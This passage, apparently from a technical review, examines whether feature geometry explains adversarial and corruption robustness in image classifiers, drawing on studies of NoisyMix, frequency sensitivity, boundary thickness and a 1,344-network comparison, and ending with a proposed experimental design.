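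In matched comparisons, feature displacement reliably separates adversarially trained networks from standard ones. In all 45 combinations of training attack, test attack and budget, the features of the adversarially trained networks moved no further on average than those of the standard networks.

How far features move is a less reliable guide to how much a defense helps. Under FGSM at the highest budget, FGSM training cut the loss of accuracy from 85.6 to 32.6 points and displacement from 0.414 to 0.206. Max-scaled training cut the loss only to 72.1 points but displacement to 0.300, which is about a quarter of FGSM training's improvement in accuracy and more than half of its improvement in displacement. This can happen because displacement changes gradually, while accuracy changes only when features cross a decision boundary.

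The displacement and recovery figures above also depend on how Ismalej and colleagues processed the features. They first compressed the 64 features of the penultimate layer to three coordinates, using a method designed for visualisation. Their appendix repeats the measurements on the raw features, where the ranking is less consistent. One measure, maximum mean discrepancy, compares the whole distribution of attacked features with the clean distribution. Under the L2 attack at the highest budget, its squared value was lowest for max-scaled training (0.0065), followed by L2 training (0.0072) and FGSM training (0.0089). Max-scaled training therefore looked the most stable by this measure, although it had the lowest accuracy of the three under that attack.

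Neighbour recovery differs even more between compressed and raw features. Under FGSM at 16/255, recovery in the standard networks was 0.25 in the compressed features but 0.87 in the raw ones. These networks classified only 29.6% of the attacked images correctly, so more than half of the images moved little enough in the raw features to keep their clean versions among their ten nearest neighbours but were still misclassified.

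## Geometry and robustness to common corruptions

Networks with almost the same clean accuracy can differ widely in accuracy on corrupted images, depending on how they were trained. Part of the difference comes from which spatial frequencies a network relies on. The evidence that the geometry of its features also matters is weak, and some of it is contradictory.

### Accuracy by training regime

Erichson, Lim and colleagues (2022) made the broadest comparison in *NoisyMix*, testing ten ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet-C. The table below shows six of them. CutMix, a relative of mixup, pastes a patch of one image onto another instead of blending the two. The noise and blur columns are averages over three and four corruption types, respectively, calculated from the published results.

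| Training | Clean | All 15 corruptions | Noise | Blur | Fog | Pixelation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.1% | 39.2% | 26.7% | 35.1% | 45.8% | 44.8% |
| Mixup | 77.5% | 46.2% | 37.2% | 39.0% | 57.5% | 51.8% |
| Manifold Mixup | 76.7% | 43.9% | 33.8% | 37.4% | 54.6% | 45.7% |
| CutMix | 78.6% | 41.0% | 32.8% | 35.8% | 50.3% | 36.4% |
| NoisyMix | 77.6% | 52.3% | 52.4% | 46.0% | 52.9% | 53.2% |
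| Adversarial training | 63.9% | 32.1% | 18.8% | 32.1% | 6.2% | 57.3% |

Mixup raises accuracy on corrupted images by 7 points, although it gives almost no protection against a ten-step adversarial attack. Adversarial training lowers accuracy on corrupted images by 7 points, and the adversarially trained network classifies foggy images very poorly.

NoisyMix, proposed by Erichson and colleagues, mixes pairs of images or their hidden features, as Manifold Mixup does, and adds random noise to the mixture. It also mixes transformed copies of the same two images, such as rotated or sheared ones, and penalises the network if its predictions for the two mixtures differ. Because the network trains on noise, its high score on noise doesn't show that it is robust to unseen corruptions. But its average score excluding the three noise types is still 52.4%, compared with 42.3% for standard training.

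Erichson and colleagues tested the parts of their method separately on CIFAR-100-C, the 100-class counterpart of CIFAR-10-C, using a small WideResNet. Standard training gave 47.4% accuracy. Adding noise alone raised this by 2.1 points and feature mixing alone by 5.8, but the two together raised it by 11.3. The image transformations alone raised it by 16.6 points, and the full method reached 71.9%.

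The ranking on CIFAR-10-C is similar. A ResNet-18 scored 73.8% with standard training, 80.4% with mixup, 77.7% with Manifold Mixup and 91.2% with NoisyMix. CutMix scored 73.0%, slightly below standard training, although its clean accuracy was more than a point higher. It did poorly on noise, classifying 29.5% of images with Gaussian noise correctly, compared with 46.4% for the standard network. On ImageNet-C, CutMix was better than standard training on noise and worse on pixelation, so the corruptions it handles badly depend on the dataset.

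Label smoothing seems to make little difference to corruption robustness. In *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) report a mean corruption error on ImageNet-C of 75.2 for a ResNet-50 trained with label smoothing and 76.9 for one trained with CutMix. They give no matching figure for standard training, but Hendrycks and Dietterich measured 76.7 for a standard ResNet-50. An improvement of 1.5 points across two studies is too small to mean much, particularly since the smoothed network is also fairly accurate on clean images (76.6%).

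### The frequency account

Adversarial training does better on CIFAR-10-C, where it helps with some corruptions and hurts with others. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, explain this pattern through spatial frequency. Any image is a sum of waves, with low frequencies carrying broad variations in brightness and high frequencies carrying fine detail that changes from pixel to pixel.

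Write C(x) for the corrupted version of an image x. The corruption's share of high-frequency energy is

‖H(C(x) − x)‖² / ‖C(x) − x‖²

where H is a filter that keeps only the high frequencies. Natural images have most of their energy at low frequencies. Gaussian noise spreads its energy evenly over all frequencies, so compared with a natural image it is a high-frequency change. Many kinds of blur also mainly alter fine detail. Fog and changes in contrast are concentrated at low frequencies.

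To find which frequencies a network is sensitive to, Yin and colleagues added a single wave of fixed L2 norm to 1,000 test images, measured the error rate, and repeated this for every frequency. The standard CIFAR-10 network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. Adversarial training and training on Gaussian noise both made the network much more robust at high frequencies and slightly less robust at the lowest. When they added random noise confined to a narrow band of the lowest frequencies, the standard network's error rate was less than half that of either of the other networks.

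These differences match the accuracies on CIFAR-10-C. The last column in the table shows a network whose input images first pass through a low-pass filter, which removes high frequencies.

| Images | Standard | Noise training | Adversarial training | Low-pass filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.26% | 93.69% | 87.25% | 92.35% |
| Shot noise | 67.73% | 92.33% | 82.75% | 74.47% |
| Glass blur | 56.77% | 80.46% | 80.17% | 87.70% |
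| Pixelation | 73.17% | 89.83% | 85.31% | 91.56% |
| Brightness | 94.93% | 92.44% | 87.05% | 89.96% |
| Contrast | 82.25% | 57.03% | 77.00% | 69.17% |
| Fog | 89.97% | 71.94% | 72.63% | 81.91% |
| Average of 15 corruptions | 77.28% | 82.92% | 80.95% | 82.99% |

The low-pass network is the best evidence for the frequency account. It was trained without noise or attacks, but like the adversarially trained network, it does better on noise, blur and pixelation and worse on contrast and fog. Removing high frequencies is therefore enough to produce this trade-off.

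Whether adversarial training helps overall depends on the score. It raises average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C by 3.7 points, but it also raises mean corruption error from 100, the baseline set by the standard network, to 108. The scores differ because mean corruption error measures each corruption's error rate relative to the standard network's. Under changes in brightness, adversarial training raises the error rate from 5.1% to 13.0%, which is a loss of only 8 points of accuracy but 2.6 times the error. Most of this loss is not due to brightness, since the network is already 9 points less accurate on clean images.

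The adversarially trained network also loses less accuracy under contrast changes, relative to its own clean accuracy, than the standard network does (10 points versus 14). Under fog, however, it loses more (15 points versus 6). The strongest contrast changes can be much more harmful than the average suggests. Yin and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Ford, Gilmer and colleagues in which adversarial training reduced accuracy at the highest contrast severity from 85.66% to 55.29%.

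Adversarial training also seems to change which frequencies a network is sensitive to. PGD perturbations against the standard network were spread across all frequencies, while those against the adversarially trained network were concentrated at low ones, much as the content of natural images is. A photograph's high-frequency content is faint compared with an attack of a given size. A network can therefore resist high-frequency attacks by ignoring that content, but it needs the low frequencies to recognise the object.

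### Where the frequency account fails

Training on noise with the same frequencies as a corruption does not always make a network more robust to that corruption. Yin and colleagues trained a network on "fog noise", random noise with the same average strength as fog at every frequency. The network became more robust to single low-frequency waves, but its accuracy on fog fell at every severity, from 96.06% to 90.90% at the lowest and from 74.29% to 46.26% at the highest. Fog noise matches the strength of the waves in fog but not the way they line up, which evidently matters. Yin and colleagues suggest that low-frequency corruptions are harder to handle because natural images contain so much information at low frequencies.

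Another problem is that adversarial training should help with noise, but on ImageNet-C the adversarially trained ResNet-50 is 8 points less accurate on noise than the standard one. Its lower clean accuracy doesn't fully explain this, since the adversarially trained network keeps 29% of its clean accuracy under noise and the standard network keeps 35%. Its gains on pixelation and JPEG compression, and its sharp drop in accuracy under fog, do fit the frequency account.

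The results may be mixed partly because the same kind of training doesn't always produce the same sensitivities. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, measure sensitivity by taking the Fourier transform of the gradient with respect to the pixels. They found that the frequencies a network is most sensitive to depend on the dataset and architecture as well as the training method. They also designed a penalty that changes these sensitivities, and report that it improved accuracy in robustness tests.

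Like the Lipschitz constant L, frequency sensitivity describes how the features respond to changes in the pixels. But L measures the response in the worst direction, while robustness to a corruption depends on the response in the directions that corruption moves images. A network could therefore have a large L and still be stable under fog.

### From errors in noise to the nearest error

For Gaussian noise, a simple argument connects average accuracy with distance to the decision boundary. Ford and colleagues give the conclusion in the title of their 2019 paper, *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*. Suppose an image lies at distance d from a flat decision boundary in pixel space, and every colour value receives independent noise with standard deviation σ. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can cause an error, and that part is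 a normally distributed number with standard deviation σ. The error rate on noisy copies of the image is therefore

μ = Φ(−d/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Turning this around gives the distance to the nearest error:

d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

If σ = 0.1, with colour values between 0 and 1, and the network misclassifies 1% of the noisy copies, d is about 0.23. The noise has a typical length of 0.1 × √3072, or about 5.5, so the nearest error is about 24 times closer to the original image than a typical noisy copy is. A network can therefore classify 99% of very noisy images correctly and still have an adversarial example with a change that no person would notice.

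The formula also explains why training on noise gives so little protection against attacks. Reducing the error rate from 10% to 1% is a large improvement on noisy images, but it increases the distance to the boundary only from 0.13 to 0.23. To withstand the usual L2 budget of 0.5, the network could misclassify only about one noisy copy in 3.5 million.

The link weakens if the boundary is curved. Suppose the errors are exactly those images that lie more than 5.5 from the original. About half of the noisy copies would then be misclassified, so the flat-boundary formula would put the nearest error at distance zero, when it is actually 5.5 away. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality extends a version of the argument to error regions of any shape. If the error rate μ is below one half, at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error, but the clean image could be further away.

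The formula is also of little use when the noise is so strong that the network misclassifies most images, because it gives a negative distance for any error rate above one half. The standard ResNet-50 misclassifies 73% of noisy ImageNet-C images and the adversarially trained one 81%, so these error rates don't show which network's nearest errors are further away. They are also averages over many images, while the formula applies to one image at a time.

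There is no such formula for fog, blur or pixelation, because these corruptions don't move an image in random directions. Even for noise, the formula gives a distance in pixel space, not a margin between clusters of features.

The argument applies more closely to small everyday changes than to strong corruptions. Erichson and colleagues also tested their networks on ImageNet-P, a set of short sequences in which each frame is a slightly altered version of the one before. They measured how often the predicted label changed within a sequence, as a percentage of AlexNet's rate. The adversarially trained network scored 33.3 and the standard one 58.0. Its predictions are thus much more stable under slight changes, though it is less accurate under strong corruptions. A measure of how far features move under small perturbations would probably rank it as more robust than the standard network, and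 that ranking would be incorrect on ImageNet-C.

### Is there anything left for geometry to explain?

Clean accuracy can't explain the differences between most of these training methods. Across the ten ResNet-50 networks of Erichson and colleagues, the correlation between clean accuracy and ImageNet-C accuracy, calculated from the published results, is 0.75. It falls to 0.13 without the adversarially trained network, which is low on both. The other nine networks range from 74.9% to 78.7% in clean accuracy and from 39.2% to 52.3% in accuracy on corrupted images.

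Something other than clean accuracy must therefore separate these networks. It might be geometry, but probably not neural collapse. Label smoothing makes features collapse further than standard training does, but barely changes the corruption error. Mixup greatly improves accuracy on corrupted images, although in theory its features for unmixed images can collapse just as much as under standard training. Adversarially trained networks also collapse on clean images, yet they do worst on ImageNet-C. This comparison is rough because the measurements of collapse and accuracy come from different networks.

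A proper test would compute one geometric measure for networks trained with label smoothing, mixup and adversarial training, and compare that measure with each network's accuracy on the same corrupted images. None of the corruption studies discussed here does this. Their evidence about geometry comes mostly from changing the features or the early layers and then testing the network.

### Two attempts to change the features

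*Class selectivity* is how much more strongly a feature responds to one class than to the others. *On the relationship between class selectivity, dimensionality, and robustness* (2020) adds a term to the loss that raises or lowers selectivity. In a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, lowering selectivity consistently improved accuracy on CIFAR-10-C but made the network more vulnerable to FGSM. The paper also plots corrupted accuracy divided by clean accuracy, which helps separate the effect on corruption robustness from a general change in accuracy.

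The same geometric change can therefore improve one kind of robustness and harm the other. The result for attacks is less certain than the result for corruptions, because FGSM is a weak attack and more selective features might only have masked the gradient.

Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Class-Conditional Activation Regularization (CCAR)*, push features in the opposite direction. They divide the features of the penultimate layer into blocks, one for each class, and penalise an image's features for being active outside the block of its class:

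loss = cross-entropy + λ · (1/|O_y|) · Σ over j in O_y of h_j²

O_y is the set of features outside the block for class y, |O_y| is the number of features in it, and λ is 3. With 512 features and 100 classes, each class has a block of five features. The remaining 12 belong to no class, so the penalty discourages the network from using them for any image.

The penalty clearly changes the geometry, raising the ratio of between-class to within-class scatter on CIFAR-100 from 0.77 to 2.44. Samanta and colleagues say this makes networks more robust to label noise, corrupted inputs and adversarial attacks.

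Most of the paper's evidence concerns label noise, meaning wrong labels in the training data, rather than damaged test images. The paper measures robustness to label noise by training a new linear classifier on the frozen features. When 90% of the CIFAR-100 training labels were noisy, accuracy was 52.74% with features from standard training and 74.21% with features from CCAR. The best other method tested, which adds a contrastive loss, reached 72.34%. With no label noise, CCAR's advantage over standard training was only 1.2 points.

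The evidence on corrupted images is much weaker. The researchers compared CCAR only with standard training and only under Gaussian noise, and they report the results in a graph without exact figures. CCAR was more accurate at all three levels of Gaussian noise. But the networks were trained with 40% label noise, where CCAR was already more accurate on clean images. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, its features gave 80.52% accuracy with that much label noise, compared with 76.20% for standard training. The researchers did not correct for this difference, so some or all of CCAR's gain under Gaussian noise could come from its higher accuracy on clean images.

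The noise was also mild. Samanta and colleagues added it after normalising the images. With the usual ImageNet scaling, their strongest setting, 0.2, corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.045 in pixel values between 0 and 1. They did not test blur, fog or the other corruptions in ImageNet-C.

CCAR also did better than standard training under FGSM, but about the same under 20-step PGD, which suggests gradient masking. This result agrees with Alqithami's experiments, in which tighter classes did not improve accuracy under AutoAttack. The theory behind CCAR covers only perturbations of the features, not of the image.

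The two studies' results on corruptions conflict. CCAR is designed to make each feature respond mainly to one class, and Samanta and colleagues confirm that it does. In the 2020 experiments, such features made a network less accurate on CIFAR-10-C than less selective features did. The 2020 result is more convincing because it covers 19 types of corruption and takes clean accuracy into account. In both studies, greater selectivity went with better results under FGSM, but CCAR's failure under PGD suggests that this advantage would disappear under a stronger attack.

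### Robustness in the early layers

Yang and colleagues examined where in a network corruptions do their damage, which the studies of selectivity and CCAR don't show. They trained linear classifiers on the features at several depths of a ResNet-50 and compared their accuracy on clean and corrupted images. Mixup narrowed the gap between the two at layers 40 and 49 but left it almost unchanged at layers 1 and 10. AugMix, which trains on combinations of transformed images, had the same effect. The better performance of these methods on corrupted images therefore appears to come from the deeper layers.

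Yang and colleagues then followed a ResNet-18 through training, using CKA to compare the features of clean images with those of their corrupted copies. In the first layers, similarity was highest early in training and then declined, more steeply for stronger corruptions. In the deeper layers, it fluctuated without a clear trend. The estimated amount of information shared between clean and corrupted features also declined in the early layers. They conclude that the early layers of networks become robust and then lose that robustness as training continues.

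They propose two ways to preserve these layers:

- Early-Phase Stabilization stops updating the early layers after a chosen epoch and continues to train the rest.
- Asymmetric Weight Reversion resets the early layers to weights saved at an earlier epoch, then trains them with a much lower learning rate.

On ImageNet-C, these methods raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 39.2% to 42.5% and 43.1%. Clean accuracy can't explain the gains, since it usually stayed about the same or fell. In a wide ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-100, for example, resetting the early layers lowered the corruption error from 88.3 to 71.8, while clean accuracy fell from 85.6% to 85.3%. The improvement was much smaller in most other architectures. For the ResNet-50 with label smoothing, freezing the early layers lowered the corruption error on ImageNet-C from 75.2 to 72.7, but raised it from 77.1 to 77.7 on a second benchmark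 with different corruptions. It also lowered clean accuracy by 2.1 points.

The experiments support the claim that long training of the early layers harms corruption robustness, but they don't clearly show whether those layers first learn something robust. Yang and colleagues varied the epoch at which they froze the early layers from 0 to 40. Their method beat standard training at every freezing epoch they tried, and worked slightly better the earlier they froze the layers. In their algorithm, freezing at epoch 0 leaves the early layers at their random starting values. If random layers do as well as briefly trained ones, the benefit may come from preventing these layers from adapting to fine detail. The frequency measurements fit this explanation, because both methods made fewer errors at middle and high frequencies.

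Yang and colleagues also measured how much intrinsic dimension and effective rank differ between clean and corrupted images. Effective rank is a number of dimensions based on how evenly the variance is spread, similar in purpose to the participation ratio. At all five levels of severity, the differences were smaller with their two methods than with standard training, so the more robust networks had more stable geometry under corruption. But the comparison covers only three training methods, and measuring the differences requires the corrupted images themselves. Yang and colleagues report no correlation between the geometric differences and accuracy, and their methods change the weights of the early layers directly, so the stable geometry could be a result of the robustness and not its cause.

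## Comparisons across many models, and why correlations mislead

Most studies of feature geometry compare only a few training methods, too few for a reliable correlation. Even in a large sample, a measure can correlate strongly with robustness across a mixed set of networks and still rank networks wrongly when they share a training method. The largest study, of 1,344 networks, tested measures of weights, outputs and gradients, but not of feature geometry. Some of those measures predict well how much a network overfits, but none predicts its robust accuracy nearly as well.

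### How pooling creates a correlation

Take six invented networks, three with standard training and three with adversarial training:

| Training | NC1 | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.1 | 0% |
| Standard | 0.2 | 0% |
| Standard | 0.3 | 0% |
| Adversarial | 0.6 | 52% |
| Adversarial | 0.7 | 50% |
| Adversarial | 0.8 | 48% |

Across all six networks, the correlation between NC1 and robust accuracy is about +0.94, so less collapsed networks appear to be much more robust. Among the three adversarially trained networks, however, the correlation is −1, with robust accuracy falling as collapse decreases. The correlation is undefined for the standard networks because they all have the same robust accuracy.

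The correlation of +0.94 comes almost entirely from the difference between the two groups. A straight line fitted to all six networks predicts a gain of about 9 points of robust accuracy for every 0.1 added to NC1, but among the three adversarially trained networks the same increase is associated with a 2-point drop. Anyone who used the line to choose among those three would pick the least robust. Subtracting each group's average from its values before computing the correlation gives −0.71.

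Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. Pooling can also hide a correlation that exists within every group, if the groups differ in some way unrelated to robustness.

### Boundary thickness

Yang, Khanna and colleagues (2020), in *Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models*, compare training methods by a single geometric quantity. It describes the space of images rather than the space of features. They start from an image x_r that the network assigns to class i, and use an attack to find a nearby image x_s in another class j. Along the line between the two, they track g, the probability of class i minus the probability of class j. The boundary thickness is

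Θ = average of [ ‖x_r − x_s‖ · (share of the line on which α < g < β) ]

With the usual settings, α = 0 and β = 0.75, thickness is the distance over which the network goes from fairly confident to undecided. If the line has length 1 and g lies between 0 and 0.75 on 30% of it, the thickness is 0.3. A thin boundary means the network's confidence drops over a very short distance, so thickness partly reflects how sensitive the network is to changes in the pixels, which we can't measure from the features of clean images.

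One study compared three training methods on CIFAR-10 across several architectures: training without weight decay, standard training with weight decay, and mixup. Mixup gave the thickest decision boundaries and training without weight decay the thinnest. Accuracy on the corrupted images of CIFAR-10-C followed the same order in every architecture. In a related experiment with the same three methods, clean accuracy was 91.8% without weight decay, 94.3% with it and 93.8% with mixup. Clean accuracy could explain why weight decay helps on corrupted images, but not why mixup helps more. However, there are only three points per architecture, and any other property that mixup increases would fit them equally well.

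The comparison among adversarially trained networks is stronger. Yang, Khanna and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks against PGD at 8/255 and changed one thing at a time: the learning rate, two kinds of weight penalty, early stopping, or cutout, which blanks part of each training image. Networks with thicker boundaries had higher robust test accuracy and a smaller gap between robust accuracy on training and test images. The average distance to the boundary, measured in the direction of an attack, did not distinguish the more robust networks from the less robust ones.

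They also prove a link between mixup and thickness for two classes. If a network fits every mixup blend perfectly, its probabilities change at a constant rate along the line between two training images of different classes. No other function has a larger minimum thickness on that line, where the minimum is over all intervals from α to β of a given width. But the theorem concerns lines between training images, while the experiments measure thickness towards adversarial examples. They point out that a function that swings back and forth between the classes several times can reach the same thickness, although it is more fragile.

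To thicken the boundary further, they propose noisy mixup, which sometimes replaces one of the two images with pure noise and labels the noise as an extra class. These are the results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

| Test | Mixup | Noisy mixup |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 96.0% | 94.4% |
| CIFAR-10-C | 78.5% | 83.6% |
| Attack transferred from another network | 46.3% | 78.0% |
| 20-step PGD, 4/255 | 6.3% | 25.7% |
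| 20-step PGD, 8/255 | 2.0% | 11.7% |

Noisy mixup thickens the boundary and improves every score except clean accuracy. But it also trains the network on noise, which improves accuracy on noisy images anyway. On CIFAR-100, accuracy on corrupted images rose by only 1.2 points, and accuracy under PGD at 8/255 was 1.5%. So the thicker boundary was at best a small part of what a network needs to withstand an attack of the usual size.

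### The study of 1,344 networks

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Robustness Measures*, tested boundary thickness and 16 other measures on a much larger set of CIFAR-10 networks. They varied eight settings:

- architecture (ResNet-18 or one of two WideResNets)
- training method (standard, adversarial training, TRADES or MART, another variant of adversarial training)
- number of attack steps in training (1 or 10)
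- optimiser (ordinary gradient descent, or a version that also perturbs the weights)
- batch size (four values)
- data augmentation, extra data and early stopping (each on or off)

Standard training has no attack steps, so these settings allow exactly 1,344 combinations. Each combination therefore seems to have been trained only once, which leaves no way to see how much the results vary by chance.

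The main quantity predicted in the study is the robust generalisation gap, which is robust accuracy on training images minus robust accuracy on test images, both under ten-step PGD at 8/255. A smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean a more robust network. A network with robust accuracy of 55% on training images and 50% on test images has a gap of 5 points, while one with 100% and 55% has a gap of 45 points but is more robust on new images. Gaps in the study ranged from 0 to 70 points. Some networks reached 100% on attacked training images, but none exceeded 65% on attacked test images.

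Kim and colleagues measure correlation with Kendall's τ, which is the average score over all pairs of networks. A pair scores +1 if the network with the higher value of the measure also has the larger gap, and −1 if it has the smaller gap. A τ of 0.79 means that about 90% of pairs are in the same order. Using ranks reduces the effect of pooling but doesn't remove it, and the six invented networks still have a τ of +0.40.

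An earlier method varies one setting, holds the other seven fixed, computes τ for each such small group, and averages the results. Kim and colleagues found that these values varied enormously from group to group. Some of that variation is built in, because a setting with two values gives groups of two networks, where τ can only be +1 or −1 unless there is a tie. Their alternative holds one setting fixed and lets the others vary:

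π_k = average over the values v of setting k of τ(all networks with setting k equal to v)

For the training method, for example, they compute τ separately among the standard, adversarially trained, TRADES and MART networks, then average the four values. Each τ therefore compares only networks trained with the same method. Grouping by architecture instead would still mix robust and non-robust networks.

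Fixing a setting has the clearest effect on the product of the layers' Frobenius norms, a measure of weight size (each norm is the square root of the sum of a layer's squared weights). Its τ with the gap is 0.18 when the models are pooled, but averages 0.37 within a single architecture. Pooling hides the relation because the WideResNets have much larger values than ResNet-18, whatever their gap.

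### Which measures held up

The table gives τ for seven of the measures. Kim and colleagues computed all of them on training images. The middle column covers only networks with a low loss on attacked training images, which excludes the non-robust ones.

| Measure | Gap, all networks | Gap, robust networks | Robust test accuracy, all networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability margin, attacked images | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
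| Probability margin, clean images | 0.24 | 0.63 | −0.14 |
| Size of the gradient with respect to the pixels | −0.42 | −0.63 | −0.17 |
| Path norm | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.02 |
| Boundary thickness | −0.02 | −0.50 | 0.32 |
| Local sensitivity | −0.23 | 0.04 | −0.40 |
| Sharpness | −0.07 | −0.26 | 0.18 |

The probability margin is the probability of the correct class minus the highest probability of any other. Path norm is the sum of a network's outputs when every weight is squared and every input is 1. Local sensitivity is the largest change in the outputs that PGD can cause, divided by the change in the pixels. Sharpness is how much the loss rises when the weights move a short distance in the direction that increases it most.

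The margin on attacked training images is the best predictor of the gap between training and test accuracy under attack, and networks with larger margins have larger gaps. This is less surprising given that a large margin under attack means the network fits its attacked training images well. No network exceeded 65% accuracy on attacked test images, so one that reaches 100% on attacked training images must have a gap of at least 35 points.

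*Understanding Adversarially Robust Generalization via Weight-Curvature Index* (2024) infers from this correlation that increasing the margin beyond a threshold may make robust generalisation worse. The best test results occurred at intermediate losses on attacked training images, which supports the idea of a threshold. But across the whole sample, networks with larger margins under attack were usually more robust on test images (τ = +0.60 between this margin and robust test accuracy), despite their larger gaps. The margin on clean images has almost no relation to robust accuracy.

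The size of the pixel gradient was the most dependable predictor of the gap. When Kim and colleagues compared only networks with similar losses on attacked training images, its τ with the gap was still −0.35, while no other measure exceeded 0.25 in absolute value. Gradient size and the margin also predicted the gap consistently among more than 100 published networks from RobustBench, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. But gradient size correlates only weakly with robust accuracy.

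Boundary thickness does not correlate with the gap when all the networks are pooled. The correlation is strong among networks trained with ordinary adversarial training, as Yang, Khanna and colleagues had reported, but not when networks trained with TRADES and MART are included. So their result held for the networks they studied but did not extend to closely related training methods.

Most measures of flatness, which describe how little the loss changes when the weights do, correlated poorly with the gap. One exception measures how much random noise in the weights a network tolerates before its error on attacked images rises by 10 points. Its pooled τ with robust test accuracy is 0.61, among the highest in the study. When the training method is fixed, τ averages only 0.29 and varies widely between methods. The measure differs greatly between robust and non-robust networks, probably because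 a non-robust network already misclassifies nearly every attacked image, so noise can hardly raise its error further. As in the invented example, the large pooled correlation mostly reflects the difference between the two groups.

Robust accuracy was much harder to predict than the gap. Kim and colleagues fitted linear formulas that combined each measure with the loss on attacked training images. These formulas explained 86% to 91% of the variation in the gap but only 4% to 48% of the variation in robust test accuracy.

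### Other sources of false or unstable correlations

Weak attacks can inflate the apparent benefit of a geometric change. In the noisy mixup experiment, robust accuracy is 32 points higher with the thicker boundary under a transferred attack, but only 10 points higher under PGD with the same budget. Label smoothing is a more extreme case, because it masks gradients enough that even PGD overestimates robustness. Comparing networks tested with different attacks is also misleading, because attacks with the same nominal budget can differ greatly in strength.

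Clean accuracy can produce a correlation between two things that have no other connection. Across the 52 ImageNet networks that Yadav studied, feature dimension had a correlation of 0.50 with clean accuracy. Suppose clean accuracy in turn had a correlation of 0.90 with accuracy on ImageNet-C. Dimension would then correlate with ImageNet-C accuracy at 0.50 × 0.90 = 0.45, even if it told us nothing about corruptions beyond what clean accuracy does. A partial correlation removes this effect. For geometry G, robustness R and clean accuracy A, it is

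r(G, R given A) = [r(G, R) − r(G, A) · r(R, A)] / √[(1 − r(G, A)²)(1 − r(R, A)²)]

In this example the numerator is 0.45 − 0.45, so the partial correlation is zero.

Some measures change with a network's confidence even when its decisions stay the same. For a linear classifier with two classes and weights w, Yang, Khanna and colleagues show that the boundary thickness is a constant divided by ‖w‖. With their usual settings, the constant is ln 7, or about 1.95. If ‖w‖ starts at 1, doubling the weights and the offset halves the thickness from 1.95 to 0.97. The boundary doesn't move, so every image stays the same distance from it and robust accuracy is unchanged. Training with soft labels makes networks less confident, and could increase boundary thickness for this reason alone.

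The result can depend on which layer is measured. Natekar and Sharma found the first layer most suitable for comparing networks with different layouts, although deeper layers had given their best scores on the public tasks. Reporting only the best of many layers also makes false positives more likely. With ten independent tests at the 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false positive is 40%. Layers of one network aren't independent, so the true chance would be lower, but still above 5%.

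The choice of training or test images for the measurements also matters. An earlier study measured local sensitivity on test images and concluded that lower sensitivity went with a larger robust generalisation gap, which made smoothness look harmful. Kim and colleagues measured it on training images and could not confirm the harm. The earlier study also used fewer than 20 networks, so the disagreement could come from either the choice of images or the number of networks.

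A sample that looks large may contain few independent networks. Yadav's 52 networks come from only 13 architecture families, and members of a family tend to have similar geometry and accuracy. If all 52 counted as independent, a correlation of 0.50 would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.26 to 0.68. If each family counted once, the interval would run from −0.07 to 0.82 and include zero. The correct interval presumably lies between these two. Salvatore and colleagues have only 18 networks, and even if all of them were independent, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.47 to be distinguishable from zero.

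### An experiment that would answer the question

A decisive test would need enough networks within each training regime, and enough regimes, to separate the two kinds of correlation. One workable design crosses three training methods (standard training, adversarial training and TRADES) with label smoothing on or off and mixup on or off, which gives 12 regimes. Using two architectures, three strengths of weight decay and five random seeds for each combination gives 30 networks per regime, or 360 in total.

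Crossing the regimes lets us compare, for example, label smoothing with and without adversarial training, so that a change in geometry doesn't always come with the same change in robustness. Repeating each combination with five seeds shows how much geometry and robustness vary by chance. The five networks from one combination are not independent settings, so the analysis should treat them as a cluster.

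For every network, the experimenters would then collect:

1. NC1, NC2, participation ratio and intrinsic dimension on clean images, at layers chosen in advance, separately for training images and held-out images.
2. Clean accuracy and the typical size of the logits.
3. Accuracy under AutoAttack at several budgets.
4. Accuracy on every corruption in CIFAR-10-C.

Comparisons need several attack budgets because standard networks all score about zero at 8/255 but would probably get different scores at 1/255 or less. Geometry and robustness should also be measured on different images, so that a few unusual images can't affect both measurements.

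AutoAttack takes a lot of compute, but running it on a sample of images is manageable. Kim and colleagues avoided it because they needed attacks on all training and test images, which they estimated would take at least a year on six GPUs. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) instead ran AutoAttack at several budgets on 1,024 validation images. At the speed implied by Kim and colleagues' estimate, that many images take around 40 minutes per network, so 360 networks would need about ten days on one GPU for each budget. Using a sample makes the results less precise, with a standard error of about 1.6 points for a robust accuracy of 50%.

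Using PGD instead would usually give similar results. Kim and colleagues compared the two attacks on 30 networks from RobustBench, and the resulting gaps were almost proportional for all but two. In a small sample, networks like those two could create a false correlation.

The main result would be the partial correlation between each geometric measure and robustness within each regime, controlling for clean accuracy and, in a second analysis, for the size of the logits. The experiment should report the worst regime along with the average, because an average can hide serious failures. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) showed this for ordinary generalisation, using 1.6 million comparisons to check 24 measures. No measure ranked networks reliably in every environment on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, although some did well in most of them.

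A comparison across models should also check that its measures are stable. *Position: Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile* (2025) argues that small changes to a network's size, optimiser or stopping time usually leave its performance nearly unchanged, so a measure that captures why the network performs well should be about as stable. If NC1 differed tenfold between two seeds with the same robust accuracy, a correlation across regimes would mean little.

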